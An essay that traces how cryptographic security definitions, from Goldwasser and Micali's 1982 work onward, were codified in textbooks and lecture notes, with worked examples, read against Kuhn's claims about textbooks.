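# Textbooks and graduate courses that codified cryptographic definitions

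## What a security definition is, and what Kuhn said about textbooks

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret, or detect tampering with it, when other people have access to the channel that carries it. For most of its history, people designed ciphers by ingenuity and trusted them until somebody broke them. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined mathematically what it means for encryption to be secure, then proved that a particular scheme met the definition, assuming that a certain problem is hard to solve. Over the next twenty years other researchers did the same for digital signatures, message authentication and many other tasks. Their definitions were spread across research papers, often in several versions, until lecture notes and textbooks collected them. Anyone writing such a book has to choose one version of each definition to teach. Codification means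 fixing what newcomers learn in this way.

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Thomas Kuhn, 1962) gives the best-known account of what textbooks do for a science. Cryptography is a recent case on which to test that account, and most of the papers, notes and books are still available. The result also matters to younger fields that hope to settle their vocabulary by teaching it, such as AI alignment (roughly, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend).

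### The general form of a definition

A scheme is a set of algorithms for some task. An encryption scheme has one algorithm that generates keys, one that turns a message into a ciphertext, and one that turns the ciphertext back into the message. An adversary is any algorithm that tries to defeat the scheme. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 textbook by Katz and Lindell, gives the pattern that security definitions follow, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Each definition has to state what counts as a break and what power the adversary has.

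The break is whatever counts as success for the adversary, such as finding the key, recovering the whole message, or learning any single fact about the message. Each choice gives a different definition, and a scheme can meet one and fail another.

A security definition specifies the adversary's access and computing time. The adversary may only be able to eavesdrop, or it may also be able to obtain encryptions of messages it chooses (a chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA), or decryptions of ciphertexts it chooses as well (a chosen-ciphertext attack, or CCA). The definition does not restrict the adversary's strategy, so a secure scheme must resist every algorithm with the stated access and time, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is a much stronger requirement than resisting a list of known attacks.

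Read literally, though, the pattern is too strict for any ordinary cipher. If the key is $n$ bits long, an adversary that guesses it at random will be right with probability $2^{-n}$, and one that tries all $2^n$ keys is certain to find it. Cryptographers therefore loosen the pattern. They consider only efficient adversaries, whose running time is below some polynomial in the key length $n$, and they allow a negligible probability of success, meaning one smaller than one over any polynomial in $n$ once the key is long enough. In symbols, $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible if for every positive polynomial $p$ there is a length $n_0$ such that $\varepsilon(n) < 1/p(n)$ for all $n > n_0$.

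The phrase "once the key is long enough" matters because a negligible function can exceed a non-negligible one when keys are short. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not, yet for 20-bit keys $2^{-n}$ is the larger of the two, about one in a million against one in ten trillion. It drops below $1/n^{10}$ for good at 59 bits, and at 128 bits the two values are $2^{-128}$ and $2^{-70}$. Using polynomials to define both loosenings makes them compatible, because an adversary with a negligible chance of success can repeat its attack $n^5$ times, or any other polynomial number of times, and its overall chance is still negligible.

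So the working version of the pattern runs: for every efficient algorithm with the stated access, the probability that it achieves the stated break is negligible in the key length. (If the break is a guess between two possibilities, a coin flip already succeeds half the time, and the definition limits how far the adversary can get above one half.)

### What a reduction does

For most schemes, nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that they meet definitions like this. Such a proof would settle questions in computational complexity theory that, according to Katz and Lindell, seem far from an answer. Cryptographers instead state an assumption, for example that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes with more than negligible probability, and prove that the scheme is secure if the assumption is true. They usually do this with a reduction, a procedure that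 would turn any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to the problem assumed to be hard.

A toy case shows the mechanism. It is a stripped-down version of a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The receiver picks two primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product $N$. Take 7 and 11, so $N = 77$. To send a number, the sender squares it, divides by $N$ and transmits the remainder. The message 10 becomes 100, which leaves 23. The receiver, who knows the primes, can compute square roots efficiently and finds four numbers whose squares leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. (A usable scheme needs some way to mark which of the four the sender meant.)

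Now fill in the blanks. The adversary sees $N$ and the ciphertext of a random message, and it must be efficient. The break is to find any one of the four roots. Suppose some adversary manages this with probability $\varepsilon$. Then anyone who wants to factor $N$ can do the following:

1. Pick a random number $r$ below $N$ that shares no factor with it, and compute the remainder $c$ of $r^2$.
2. Run the adversary on $c$, which has exactly the distribution of a genuine ciphertext.
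3. If the adversary returns a root $s$, compute the greatest common divisor of $r - s$ and $N$.

Since $r^2$ and $s^2$ leave the same remainder, $N$ divides $r^2 - s^2 = (r-s)(r+s)$. If $s$ is neither $r$ nor $N - r$, then $N$ divides the product but neither factor, so one prime must divide $r - s$ and the other must divide $r + s$, and step 3 yields a prime. With $r = 10$, the answer 32 gives a difference of 22, which shares the divisor 11 with 77, and the answer 45 gives a difference of 35, which shares the divisor 7. The answers 10 and 67 are useless. But the adversary sees only the ciphertext 23, which is the same for all four roots, so it cannot favor the useless pair, and when it succeeds, its answer is useful half the time.

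The procedure therefore factors $N$ with probability $\varepsilon/2$, using one run of the adversary and a little arithmetic. If $\varepsilon$ is not negligible, then neither is $\varepsilon/2$, which contradicts the assumption about factoring. Hence no such adversary exists. The argument does not depend on how the adversary works.

The same toy example also shows why it matters how the blanks are filled in. Suppose the sender only ever transmits 10 for "yes" or 12 for "no". An eavesdropper can square both, get 23 and 67, and read every message by comparing the ciphertext with those two values. Or suppose the adversary can persuade the receiver to decrypt ciphertexts and reply with one of the roots. The adversary can then carry out the three steps itself, using the receiver in place of the attacking algorithm, and soon find the primes. The proof is still correct in both situations, but it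 covers only random messages and an adversary who only listens. People in the field have to agree on whether that was the right thing to prove, because they cannot settle it by mathematics alone.

### Paradigms, normal science and the state before them

Kuhn studied this kind of agreement. He took a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949, then turned to the history of science. In his preface, he recalls spending 1958–59 at a research center full of social scientists, where he was struck by the number of open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists rarely argued about such things, and he doubted that this was because they had firmer answers. He attributed the difference to paradigms, his term for achievements that a whole community recognizes and that for a time supply it with model problems and solutions.

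Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of it, and in a postscript dated 1969 Kuhn reduced them to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share and work from. That includes formulas they use without dispute, such as $f = ma$; models of what the world consists of; values such as accuracy and simplicity; and standard solved problems. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one of those solved problems, which he proposed to call an exemplar. Physics students all begin with the same exemplars, such as the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and planetary orbits. Their training later diverges, so solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation but share only its elementary applications.

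In the postscript, Kuhn says that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners rather than to a subject matter, so anyone applying the idea to a new field has to find the group first. It may have only a hundred members or fewer, and they don't have to agree about everything. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with Dalton's laws of proportion, though some of them vehemently denied that atoms existed.

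Normal science is research that takes such a paradigm for granted. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* and the one after it, Kuhn describes it as "mopping-up": measuring more precisely the facts that matter under the paradigm, bringing theory and observation closer together, and working out what was left vague in the original achievement. For instance, Newton had no need to estimate the universal gravitational constant that his theory implied, but physicists kept measuring it from the eighteenth century on. When an attempt fails, researchers fault the attempt rather than the paradigm, just as a chess player working on a set problem faults a failed move rather than the rules of chess.

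Kuhn calls a field pre-paradigm (now usually preparadigmatic) before it reaches that point, when its workers do not yet agree on basic problems, terms and methods. His most detailed example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as basic and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Still others began from conduction, described electricity as a fluid, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. All did experiments, and most read one another's work. Benjamin Franklin's fluid theory then explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. This success did more than anything else to win over the next generation, even though the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively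 charged bodies. Kuhn says electricians stopped having to argue about foundations sometime between 1740 and 1780.

Kuhn had written as if the early schools had no paradigms, but in the 1969 postscript he wrote that each school had its own. When a field matures, it acquires a different sort of paradigm, one that identifies puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever enough person will solve them.

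### Four claims about textbooks

Kuhn already contrasted creative science with the finished product in textbooks in his Lowell lectures of 1951, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*. His remarks about textbooks in *Structure* are spread over several chapters and contain at least four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

One of Kuhn's claims is that once a field has a paradigm, researchers can leave its foundations to textbook writers. Before Newton, according to *The Route to Normal Science*, every writer on optics felt "forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and addressed rival schools as much as nature. With a paradigm, researchers start where the textbook stops and write brief articles that only colleagues can follow, whereas Franklin and Darwin wrote books for anyone interested in the subject. It is easy to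 check this claim roughly by comparing how much space research publications give to defining and defending basic concepts before and after the textbooks arrive. If researchers kept rebuilding the basics at the same length afterwards, that would count against it.

Kuhn also holds that students learn what "force" or "mass" means less from the book's definitions than from applying the terms to problems. The formula $f = ma$ is a sketch of a law that takes a different form in each case. For free fall it becomes $mg = m\,d^2s/dt^2$, for a simple pendulum it becomes $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,d^2\theta/dt^2$, and for a gyroscope it becomes something much harder to recognize. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end of it. The difficulty goes away when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Kuhn thinks that this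 ability to see likenesses is the main thing the exercises teach, and that much of it never turns into rules that anyone could state. This implies that a community can share its solved problems while disagreeing about the rules behind them or having no view about those rules. A subject whose teaching starts with explicit formal definitions is a hard test of Kuhn's claim.

Kuhn also argued that when the language, problems or standards of a science change, its textbooks must be rewritten, and that the new versions make earlier scientists seem to have been working all along on today's problems. Chemistry texts credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, but Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that no such things exist. Newton credited Galileo with showing that a steady gravitational force makes a body fall a distance that grows as the square of the elapsed time,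 although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces. Each case is small, but together they lead readers to see a steady accumulation of results and no revolution. Kuhn thought this served a purpose, since detail about abandoned ideas would lend them a dignity that the profession sees no reason to give. We can test both whether textbooks change after a change of standards and whether the new ones conceal that change. A textbook that set out the discarded definitions and explained why people gave them up would be a counterexample to the second claim.

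Kuhn's last claim is that this training is narrow but effective. Science students in his day relied on textbooks until the third or fourth year of graduate school, whereas students of history or philosophy read original works from early on and always had competing answers in front of them. Kuhn called scientific education narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps orthodox theology, and also "immensely effective". It prepares people almost perfectly to solve puzzles within the tradition, but does not prepare them well to find a fresh approach when the tradition fails. He thought the community could live with that, because somebody young or new to the field usually finds one, and because a rigid community notices quickly when something has gone wrong. Elsewhere he was harsher, and *Textbooks and the Emergence of a Conceptual Trajectory* quotes him as saying that science textbooks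 do not even describe the sorts of problems that a professional may have to solve. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to specify what the training is supposed to be effective for.

### Recording agreement and keeping it going

Kuhn writes on the same page that textbooks record the stable outcome of past revolutions and that they are vehicles for perpetuating normal science. These two claims are easy to confuse.

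If textbooks record agreement, the community must settle its differences before anyone writes the result down, and the definitions in a new textbook should be the ones that leading researchers were already using. Kuhn says flatly that textbooks appear only in the aftermath of a revolution. Historians have since checked this claim against particular books, but they started late, and *Pedagogy and Research* says that *Structure* itself had helped to keep them away from textbooks.

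The claim that textbooks sustain agreement is causal, meaning that the next generation would agree less if it had learned from something else. The evidence for it would come from what readers go on to do, such as whether people who learned from different books use different definitions, or whether a version that the main textbook left out also disappears from research. A book could record an agreement accurately and have no such effect, because students were learning the same thing from their supervisors anyway. It could also have the effect when there was little agreement to record, if its author chose among several versions still in use and students took that choice as settled. Kuhn calls growing reliance on textbooks an invariable "concomitant" of a field's first paradigm, which leaves open which of the two causes the other.

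The idea that teaching holds a scientific community together is older than Kuhn. In 1935 the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck published a book on the genesis of scientific facts. Its central notion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, is the thought collective, a community whose members exchange ideas and so come to share a way of perceiving and thinking. Collectives that last for generations set up educational systems to bring in new members. Fleck called the form that knowledge takes in this initiation "textbook science", and distinguished it from the provisional, personal science of journal articles and the settled science of experts' handbooks. *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* (2024) finds two views of textbook science in Kuhn. In the first, it is a misleading reconstruction of how science reached its results, and in the second, it drives normal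 science. The paper connects the second view with Fleck's account of how textbooks stabilize a collective.

Kuhn says in his preface that Fleck's "almost unknown" book anticipated many of his own ideas, but he says little more about it there. In *The Aristotle Experience Revisited*, Jarnicki and Greif (2022) argue that Kuhn read the book as early as 1949 and never fully acknowledged it as a source, and that his theory and Fleck's are too alike for coincidence.

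## Cryptography books and lecture notes before 2001

By 1982 the best-known public-key cipher was RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had published in 1978. In a public-key cipher, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a second key that decrypts. An RSA public key consists of the product $N$ of two secret primes and an exponent $e$. To send a message $m$, the sender transmits the remainder when $m^e$ is divided by $N$. Nobody knows an efficient way to reverse this step without the primes. Introductory books usually present RSA in this bare form, which cryptographers therefore call "textbook RSA".

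It fails when only a few messages are possible, as the toy scheme in the previous section did with "yes" and "no". Let $N = 55$ and $e = 3$, and suppose an eavesdropper knows that the message is either 2 (for "sell") or 3 (for "buy"). She encrypts both, gets 8 and 27, and compares them with the ciphertext. She never has to reverse the cipher, so the difficulty of reversing it doesn't protect the message. (With numbers this small she could also take an ordinary cube root, but the comparison works just as well for 12 and 13, which become 23 and 52, and when $N$ has hundreds of digits.) For a four-digit PIN, she would need at most 10,000 trial encryptions.

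In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), Goldwasser and Micali started from weaknesses of this sort. They compared such ciphers to a handkerchief over the face. You would still recognize your mother or a close friend, and you could still see a stranger's height and hair color.

The mother stands for messages of a special form. Rabin's reduction, given in the previous section, covers only random messages, and English sentences, written as numbers, are a vanishing fraction of the numbers below $N$. Suppose an algorithm could decrypt only English sentences. To factor $N$ with it, you would square a random $r$ and run the algorithm on the result. Almost certainly none of the four square roots would be an English sentence, so the algorithm would return nothing. If you chose a sentence for $r$ instead, the algorithm would return that same sentence, which doesn't help you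 factor $N$. Rabin's proof therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that decrypts everybody's mail but doesn't help anyone factor.

A function can be hard to reverse and still reveal partial information about its input, such as particular bits. For a large prime $p$ and a suitable base $g$, nobody knows how to recover $x$ efficiently in general from the remainder of $g^x$ on division by $p$, yet anyone can find out whether $x$ is even by using a fast test for squares modulo $p$. With $p = 11$ and $g = 2$, for example, the even exponents give 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are exactly the nonzero squares modulo 11. A sender who hid a secret bit in the last place of a random $x$ would therefore reveal it. Goldwasser and Micali cared about single bits because they wanted to play poker over the telephone, where leaking the suit of a card could spoil the game. Richard Lipton had already found that an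 earlier protocol by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman leaked one bit about hidden cards.

### One definition in three versions

The 1982 definition concerns yes-or-no properties of a message that are easy to compute, such as "the message is an order to buy". Let $p$ be the probability of the more likely answer. If 70 percent of a firm's messages are orders to buy, then $p = 0.7$, and anyone who always guesses "buy" is right 70 percent of the time without seeing the ciphertext. An adversary has an $\varepsilon$ advantage if seeing the ciphertext lets it guess correctly with probability greater than $p + \varepsilon$. A system is $\varepsilon$-secure if no efficient adversary has an $\varepsilon$ advantage for any such property.

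No cipher that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext can meet this definition if the encryption key is public. Because the message determines its ciphertext, "the ciphertext of this message is an even number" is a property of the message, and an eavesdropper can check it by looking at the ciphertext. In the example above, this property separates 2 from 3, since 8 is even and 27 is odd. The property is contrived, but the definition covers every easily computed property so that nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter.

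Goldwasser and Micali's remedy was to encrypt each bit at random. The receiver in the toy example keeps $N = 55$ and also publishes the number 2, which is not a square modulo 5 or modulo 11. To send the bit 0, the sender picks a random $x$ that shares no factor with 55 and transmits the remainder of $x^2$. To send 1, she transmits the remainder of $2x^2$. Each bit then has ten possible ciphertexts:

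- for 0, the numbers 1, 4, 9, 14, 16, 26, 31, 34, 36 and 49
- for 1, the numbers 2, 7, 8, 13, 17, 18, 28, 32, 43 and 52

The receiver divides by 5. A remainder of 1 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 2 or 3 means 1. Without the primes, nobody knows an efficient way to tell which list a number belongs to, and the security proof assumes that there isn't one. An eavesdropper who encrypts both candidate messages and compares the results with the sender's ciphertext now learns essentially nothing, because for a realistic $N$ her encryption almost never matches the sender's, even when the message is the same. The ciphertext is much longer than the message, because each bit becomes a number as long as $N$.

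Two years later, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) replaced the old definition with two new ones. The first was polynomial security, which later writers mostly call indistinguishability. An efficient "message-finder", who knows the public key, looks for two messages whose encryptions an efficient "line-tapper" can tell apart, and the system is secure if this search fails. The paper explains the second, semantic security, with three games in which an adversary guesses $f(m)$, the value of some function $f$ of the message $m$. In Game 1 the adversary sees nothing, so its best strategy is to name the most likely value. In Game 2 it also sees an encryption of $m$. In Game 3 it may choose $f$ itself, knowing the encryption algorithm, before it sees the ciphertext. The system is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better in Game 3 than in Game 1.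 The function $f$ can be one that no computer can evaluate, whereas the 1982 definition covered only properties that were easy to compute. Both new definitions, like the 1982 one, assume that the adversary only eavesdrops.

They proved that polynomial security implies semantic security (later textbooks prove that the two are equivalent). They also proved that bit-by-bit encryption is polynomially secure, using a method that students now learn as the hybrid argument. Suppose a line-tapper answers "1" on 80 percent of encryptions of 0000 and on 40 percent of encryptions of 1111. Changing one bit at a time gives the sequence 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111. The rate falls by 40 points over four steps, so it must fall by at least 10 points in one of them. Anyone who wants to know whether a number $y$ belongs to the first list or the second can put $y$ in the position of the bit that changes at that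 step, encrypt the other three bits, and see what the line-tapper answers. This test is right more often than chance, which contradicts the assumption. For a message of $l$ bits, the gap shrinks by at most a factor of $l$, and a non-negligible quantity divided by a polynomial is still non-negligible.

The two people who introduced the idea published three versions of it within two years, and anyone who wanted to learn it had to find the papers and work out how the versions were related.

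### What the published textbooks taught

Dorothy Denning used her book *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) for a one-semester graduate course at Purdue University. It went to press before Goldwasser and Micali presented their paper, so it could hardly have included their definition. Denning calls a cipher breakable if an analyst can determine the message or the key from the ciphertext, or the key from pairs of messages and ciphertexts. She calls it "computationally secure, or strong" if nobody can break it "by systematic analysis with available resources".

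Katz and Lindell later taught that a security definition should state what counts as a break and what power the attacker has. Denning carefully specifies the attacker's access. She separates attacks with ciphertext only, with known messages, with chosen messages and with chosen ciphertexts, and says that people usually accept a cipher only if it withstands an attacker with any number of known message-ciphertext pairs. She takes the attacker's computing power to be whatever is available, which is sensible but too imprecise to use in a proof. A break means recovering the key or the whole message. She treats leaks of partial information as a separate problem, warning that someone browsing an encrypted personnel file could find employees on equal salaries by looking for equal ciphertexts, and refers readers to techniques in a later chapter. A cipher can therefore be strong by her definition and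 still reveal which salaries are equal.

It is unclear whether textbook RSA meets her requirements. One of them is that a cryptanalyst should find it infeasible to "systematically determine" the message from the ciphertext. She never defines "systematically", and remarks in passing that guessing may be possible, so she does not settle whether encrypting 2 and 3 and comparing the results with the ciphertext would count. Her book does contain an exact definition, Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy of 1949, under which even an adversary with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext. But as she says, no practical cipher achieves it except one, the one-time pad, which needs a secret key as long as everything the parties will ever send.

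Twelve years later, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1994), written for programmers, still used much the same vocabulary. A single page near the front covered breakable, strong and unconditionally secure algorithms, and defined a strong algorithm as one that nobody could break with available resources. The book described many algorithms and included source code for some of them, but it gave readers no standard for proving anything about a new one.

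Douglas Stinson's *Cryptography: Theory and Practice* (1995) is more mathematical. Stinson suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations, but acknowledges that nobody can prove this of any practical cipher. He offers reductions to well-studied problems instead. In the chapter on RSA, he shows that the ciphertext reveals one bit, the Jacobi symbol, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and which anyone can compute without knowing the primes. Cubing does not change it, and in the example with $N = 55$ it is $+1$ for both 2 and 8 and $-1$ for both 3 and 27. The ciphertext leaks this bit even if the eavesdropper has no short list of candidates. Stinson also teaches Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, with a version of indistinguishability, but not until the twelfth of thirteen chapters.

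The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (1996), by Alfred Menezes, Paul van Oorschot and Scott Vanstone, is a reference work that many courses used as a textbook, and Stanford's *Course Syllabus* (2011) still listed it as the free option. Its first chapter defines "breakable" much as Denning does, to mean that a third party can systematically recover messages within a reasonable time. The eighth chapter, on public-key encryption, defines polynomial and semantic security in a section near the end and states without proof that they are equivalent.

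By 1996, a diligent reader could find the 1984 definitions in books. But Stinson's textbook and the *Handbook* covered them under a special topic, probabilistic encryption, after presenting RSA as a finished cipher. Nobody was teaching from a published textbook that treated them as the standard every encryption scheme has to meet.

### Drafts and course notes

Researchers who wanted to teach that way wrote their own material. Oded Goldreich, an Israeli computer scientist who worked on several of the new definitions, had lecture notes in circulation in 1989 and began a book soon afterwards. He wrote *Foundations of Cryptography (Fragments of a Book)* (Goldreich, 1995) in 1991–92, put it on the web in February 1995 and last revised it in February 1998. In the preface, he says that the previous decade had transformed cryptography "from a semi-scientific discipline to a respectable field in theoretical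 Computer Science". He also explains that he wrote most of the text in a first burst of energy and had made little progress since, so he preferred to release it unfinished rather than wait until he had completed the original plan. He warned that nobody had carefully proofread the chapters, and he hoped that the mistakes were not fatal but could not guarantee it.

Three main chapters were nearly complete:

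- computational difficulty, about 50 pages, on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse
- pseudorandom generators, about 54 pages, on stretching a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random
- zero-knowledge proofs, about 112 pages, on convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else

The introduction to Goldreich's draft textbook, the best-known draft textbook of the new cryptography, has a section on why intuitions about security need formal treatment. An appendix has an annotated list of references, compiled mostly in February 1989. According to Goldreich's contents list, the chapters on encryption and digital signatures are two pages each. The draft therefore had no treatment of secure encryption, the definition with which the movement had begun, and Goldreich referred readers to the 1989 notes for it.

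The chapter order reflects what each author considers important. Denning begins with ciphers, while Goldreich begins with hardness and builds everything else from it. A student who worked through Goldreich's three chapters would know what it means for two distributions to be computationally indistinguishable, and could then read the definition of secure encryption as one application of that idea. Michael Luby's *Pseudorandomness and Cryptographic Applications* (1996), which grew out of a graduate course at Berkeley, takes a similar approach in a shorter published book, and for a few years it was the closest thing in print to what Goldreich was planning.

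*Lecture Notes on Cryptography* (Goldwasser and Bellare, 2001) is a set of notes from MIT that treats encryption in full. Shafi Goldwasser and Mihir Bellare compiled it for a one-week summer course they had taught every year since 1996, merging notes from Goldwasser's semester course at MIT with notes from Bellare's at the University of California, San Diego. Goldwasser's notes came largely from her students, who had taken turns writing up her lectures over the years, and Frank D'Ippolito, her teaching assistant in 1991, edited the result. The notes begin with the one-time pad and then move to adversaries with limited computing power. Goldwasser and Bellare write early on that the simple way of encrypting with a trapdoor function (one that is hard to reverse without a secret) "is not secure enough in general". Their example is RSA, which Denning had presented as a solution.

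Bellare was also writing notes with Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, under the title *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, which Katz and Lindell later used too. The copyright line starts in 1997. Bellare and Rogaway (2003) say that whoever was teaching the course updated the text a bit. They admit that this left lots of gaps and "unharmonized" parts, and hope that "with luck" the notes will one day be complete and cogent. In the 2003 version, a chapter on authenticated encryption is little more than a heading.

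Other courses relied entirely on students to write the notes. MIT's *Cryptography and Cryptanalysis Lecture notes* (2001) list seventeen lectures from one autumn term, each with the name of the student who wrote it up, and give an address for volunteers. Seven of the lectures are about defining secure public-key encryption and proving that a scheme meets the definition, including one on the hybrid argument and another on the equivalence of the two 1984 definitions.

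### Stating a definition asymptotically or concretely

The notes agreed on most of the ideas but stated them in two styles. Pseudorandom functions are useful for comparing the styles because Goldreich defines them, and so do Goldwasser and Bellare. The adversary is given a sealed box that returns a string for each string it receives. The box contains either the function under test with a random key or a function chosen at random. The adversary makes whatever queries it likes and then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two cases. A good pseudorandom function keeps this advantage small.

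How small, and for which adversaries? In the *Fragments* the answer is asymptotic. For every efficient adversary $A$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A^{F_n} = 1] - \Pr[A^{R_n} = 1]\right|$$

has to be negligible in the key length $n$, where $F_n$ is the function under test and $R_n$ is the random one. A family of functions either satisfies this or it does not.

In the chapters that Bellare wrote for the joint notes the answer is a number. For a particular function $F$, let

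$$\mathrm{Adv}_F(t, q) = \max_A \left\{\Pr[A^{F} = 1] - \Pr[A^{R} = 1]\right\},$$

where the maximum runs over all adversaries that take at most $t$ steps and ask at most $q$ questions. (The notes also limit the total length of the questions.) There is no dividing line here between secure and insecure. The definition assigns each amount of effort a best possible advantage, and the user decides what is tolerable.

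The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher in practical use, shows the difference between the asymptotic and concrete definitions. DES maps 64-bit blocks to 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. The asymptotic definition does not apply to it because its key length is fixed. The concrete definition does apply, and it reveals a weakness unrelated to the key. Under a fixed key, DES never maps two different blocks to the same output, because the receiver must be able to decrypt them. A random function eventually repeats an output, so an adversary can try to tell the two apart by submitting $q$ different blocks and checking for a repeat. A random function with 64-bit outputs produces one with probability roughly $1 - e^{-q^2/2^{65}}$. For $q = 2^{32}$, which is about 34 gigabytes of data, this probability is 39 percent, and so is the adversary's advantage. With 128-bit blocks, as in the newer Advanced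 Encryption Standard, the same number of queries gives an advantage of about $2^{-65}$.

For blocks of $n$ bits, the advantage of this attack with $q$ queries is at most about $q^2/2^{n+1}$, which is negligible for any polynomial number of queries. The asymptotic theorem is therefore that an efficient adversary cannot tell a random permutation from a random function. This is much easier to carry through a long proof than a series of numerical bounds, but an engineer cannot learn from it that 34 gigabytes is too much to encrypt with DES under one key.

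The same trade-off affects reductions. An asymptotic theorem is the same whether its reduction loses a factor of $n^5$ or nothing. A concrete theorem includes the loss in its formula, and the user has to choose a longer key to make up for it. Luby's book lies between the two styles. He measures an attack by its running time divided by its probability of success, so an attack that takes $2^{40}$ steps and succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$ has the value $2^{60}$. He grades reductions by how much of this value they preserve, but his quantities are still functions of a growing $n$.

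Goldwasser and Bellare used both asymptotic and concrete security. In their opening chapter, the adversary is an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in a security parameter $k$, while a later section on practical RSA signatures has "concrete security" in its heading. Students on the summer course had to learn to read both styles. Bellare and Rogaway chose the concrete style and put the other in a two-page chapter, "The Asymptotic Approach", between key exchange and zero-knowledge. Newcomers who learned from Goldreich's draft would have meant something different by "secure" from those who learned from Bellare and Rogaway's, though both groups would have shared the sealed box and the adversary.

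### What notes could do that papers could not

Lecture notes gave students one notation throughout, whereas notation varied across research papers. Goldwasser and Micali alone had moved within two years from an $\varepsilon$ advantage in evaluating predicates to families of circuits called message-finders and line-tappers. But terminology still varied between sets of notes, and sometimes within one, well after the idea itself had settled. In the summer of 2001, Goldwasser and Bellare's notes used "polynomial indistinguishability" in the heading of the section on defining public-key security and "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack" in the chapter on private-key encryption. A few weeks later, MIT students were writing up the public-key notion as "GM-security".

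The notes also had room for proofs. In the journal version of their paper, Goldwasser and Micali stated the lemma behind Rabin's theorem without proof and argued the theorem itself informally, as authors do when writing for colleagues. Bellare's chapter on private-key encryption has about ten pages on the security of one method, counter mode, which is a way of using a block cipher on long messages. Unlike research papers, the notes had exercises. Goldreich ends each of the three finished chapters with exercises, historical notes and open problems, and the MIT summer notes have an appendix of problems on topics from passwords to electronic cash. If Kuhn is right that people learn what a term means by applying it to problems, the exercises may have done more than the definitions themselves to establish what the terms meant.

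Authors revised these texts quickly. Goldreich kept a public list of errors beside his draft. The UC Davis web page for the Bellare–Rogaway notes dates each chapter separately, and in autumn 2003 Bellare and Rogaway changed the chapters on pseudorandom functions and symmetric encryption on consecutive days, in the middle of term. By 2008, *Lecture Notes on Cryptography* (Goldwasser and Bellare, 2008) had added newer chapters from Bellare and Rogaway, along with one on hash functions and a section headed "Why is this a good definition?" Two headings in that version read "Proof of Theorem ??" because of a broken cross-reference.

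Lecturers gave notes to their classes without review by a referee or copy editor. This habit made the notes useful, but it also left flaws such as broken headings, which are harmless. The University of Maryland's *Lecture Notes*, which Jonathan Katz posted for his course in 2002, open with a statement that he does not guarantee they are correct and a request that readers report errors. Students could accept this because they could easily ask the lecturer. A text that changed in the middle of term was a poor authority for someone learning alone, or for a researcher who wanted to cite a definition that would stay the same.

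## Goldreich's Foundations of Cryptography, 2001-2004

Goldreich put draft chapters on the web in 1995 and extensively revised them in autumn 1999. Cambridge University Press published them in June 2001 as *Foundations of Cryptography: Basic Tools*, the first of two volumes. Like the draft, it mainly covers one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and zero-knowledge proofs. The second volume, *Basic Applications*, came out in May 2004. It has about 120 pages on encryption (the draft had two), 100 on digital signatures and message authentication, and 165 on general protocols for computing with secret inputs.

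Goldreich also planned a third volume, *Beyond the Basics*, about the influence of cryptography on the rest of computer science and about more advanced kinds of security. In the preface to volume 2, he explains that he dropped it because he felt that an earlier book of his already dealt with the influence on computer science, and that a collection of surveys would suit the advanced material better.

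Goldreich's plan for a one-semester course has 28 lectures. The first fifteen come from volume 1, and encryption begins in lecture 16. Goldreich acknowledged that a course based on volume 1 alone would not really be a course in cryptography, because it would omit encryption and signatures. For three years, teachers had to take the second half of the course from other sources or from the drafts on his website.

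### Define first, then construct

Goldreich divides work on a cryptographic problem into two stages. In the definitional stage, cryptographers work out what people want from a system and state it exactly. In the constructive stage, they build a system, usually out of simpler tools, and prove that it meets the definition if the tools work as assumed. He prefers to define security by describing an ideal setting in which the task is obviously safe and requiring the real system to behave like it. For a sealed-bid auction, the ideal setting would have a trusted person collect the bids and announce only the winner. He advises against defining security by listing everything that must not happen, because nobody can complete such a list.

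Goldreich thinks the only justifiable assumptions about an adversary concern its computing power. The adversary acts after the designer has finished, so it can look for attacks the designer did not think of. It will also try to push the system into unusual states, so experience of normal conditions is a poor guide. He says designers can't rely on rules of thumb in cryptography because the attacker chooses the environment, though such rules may work where the designer knows the environment well.

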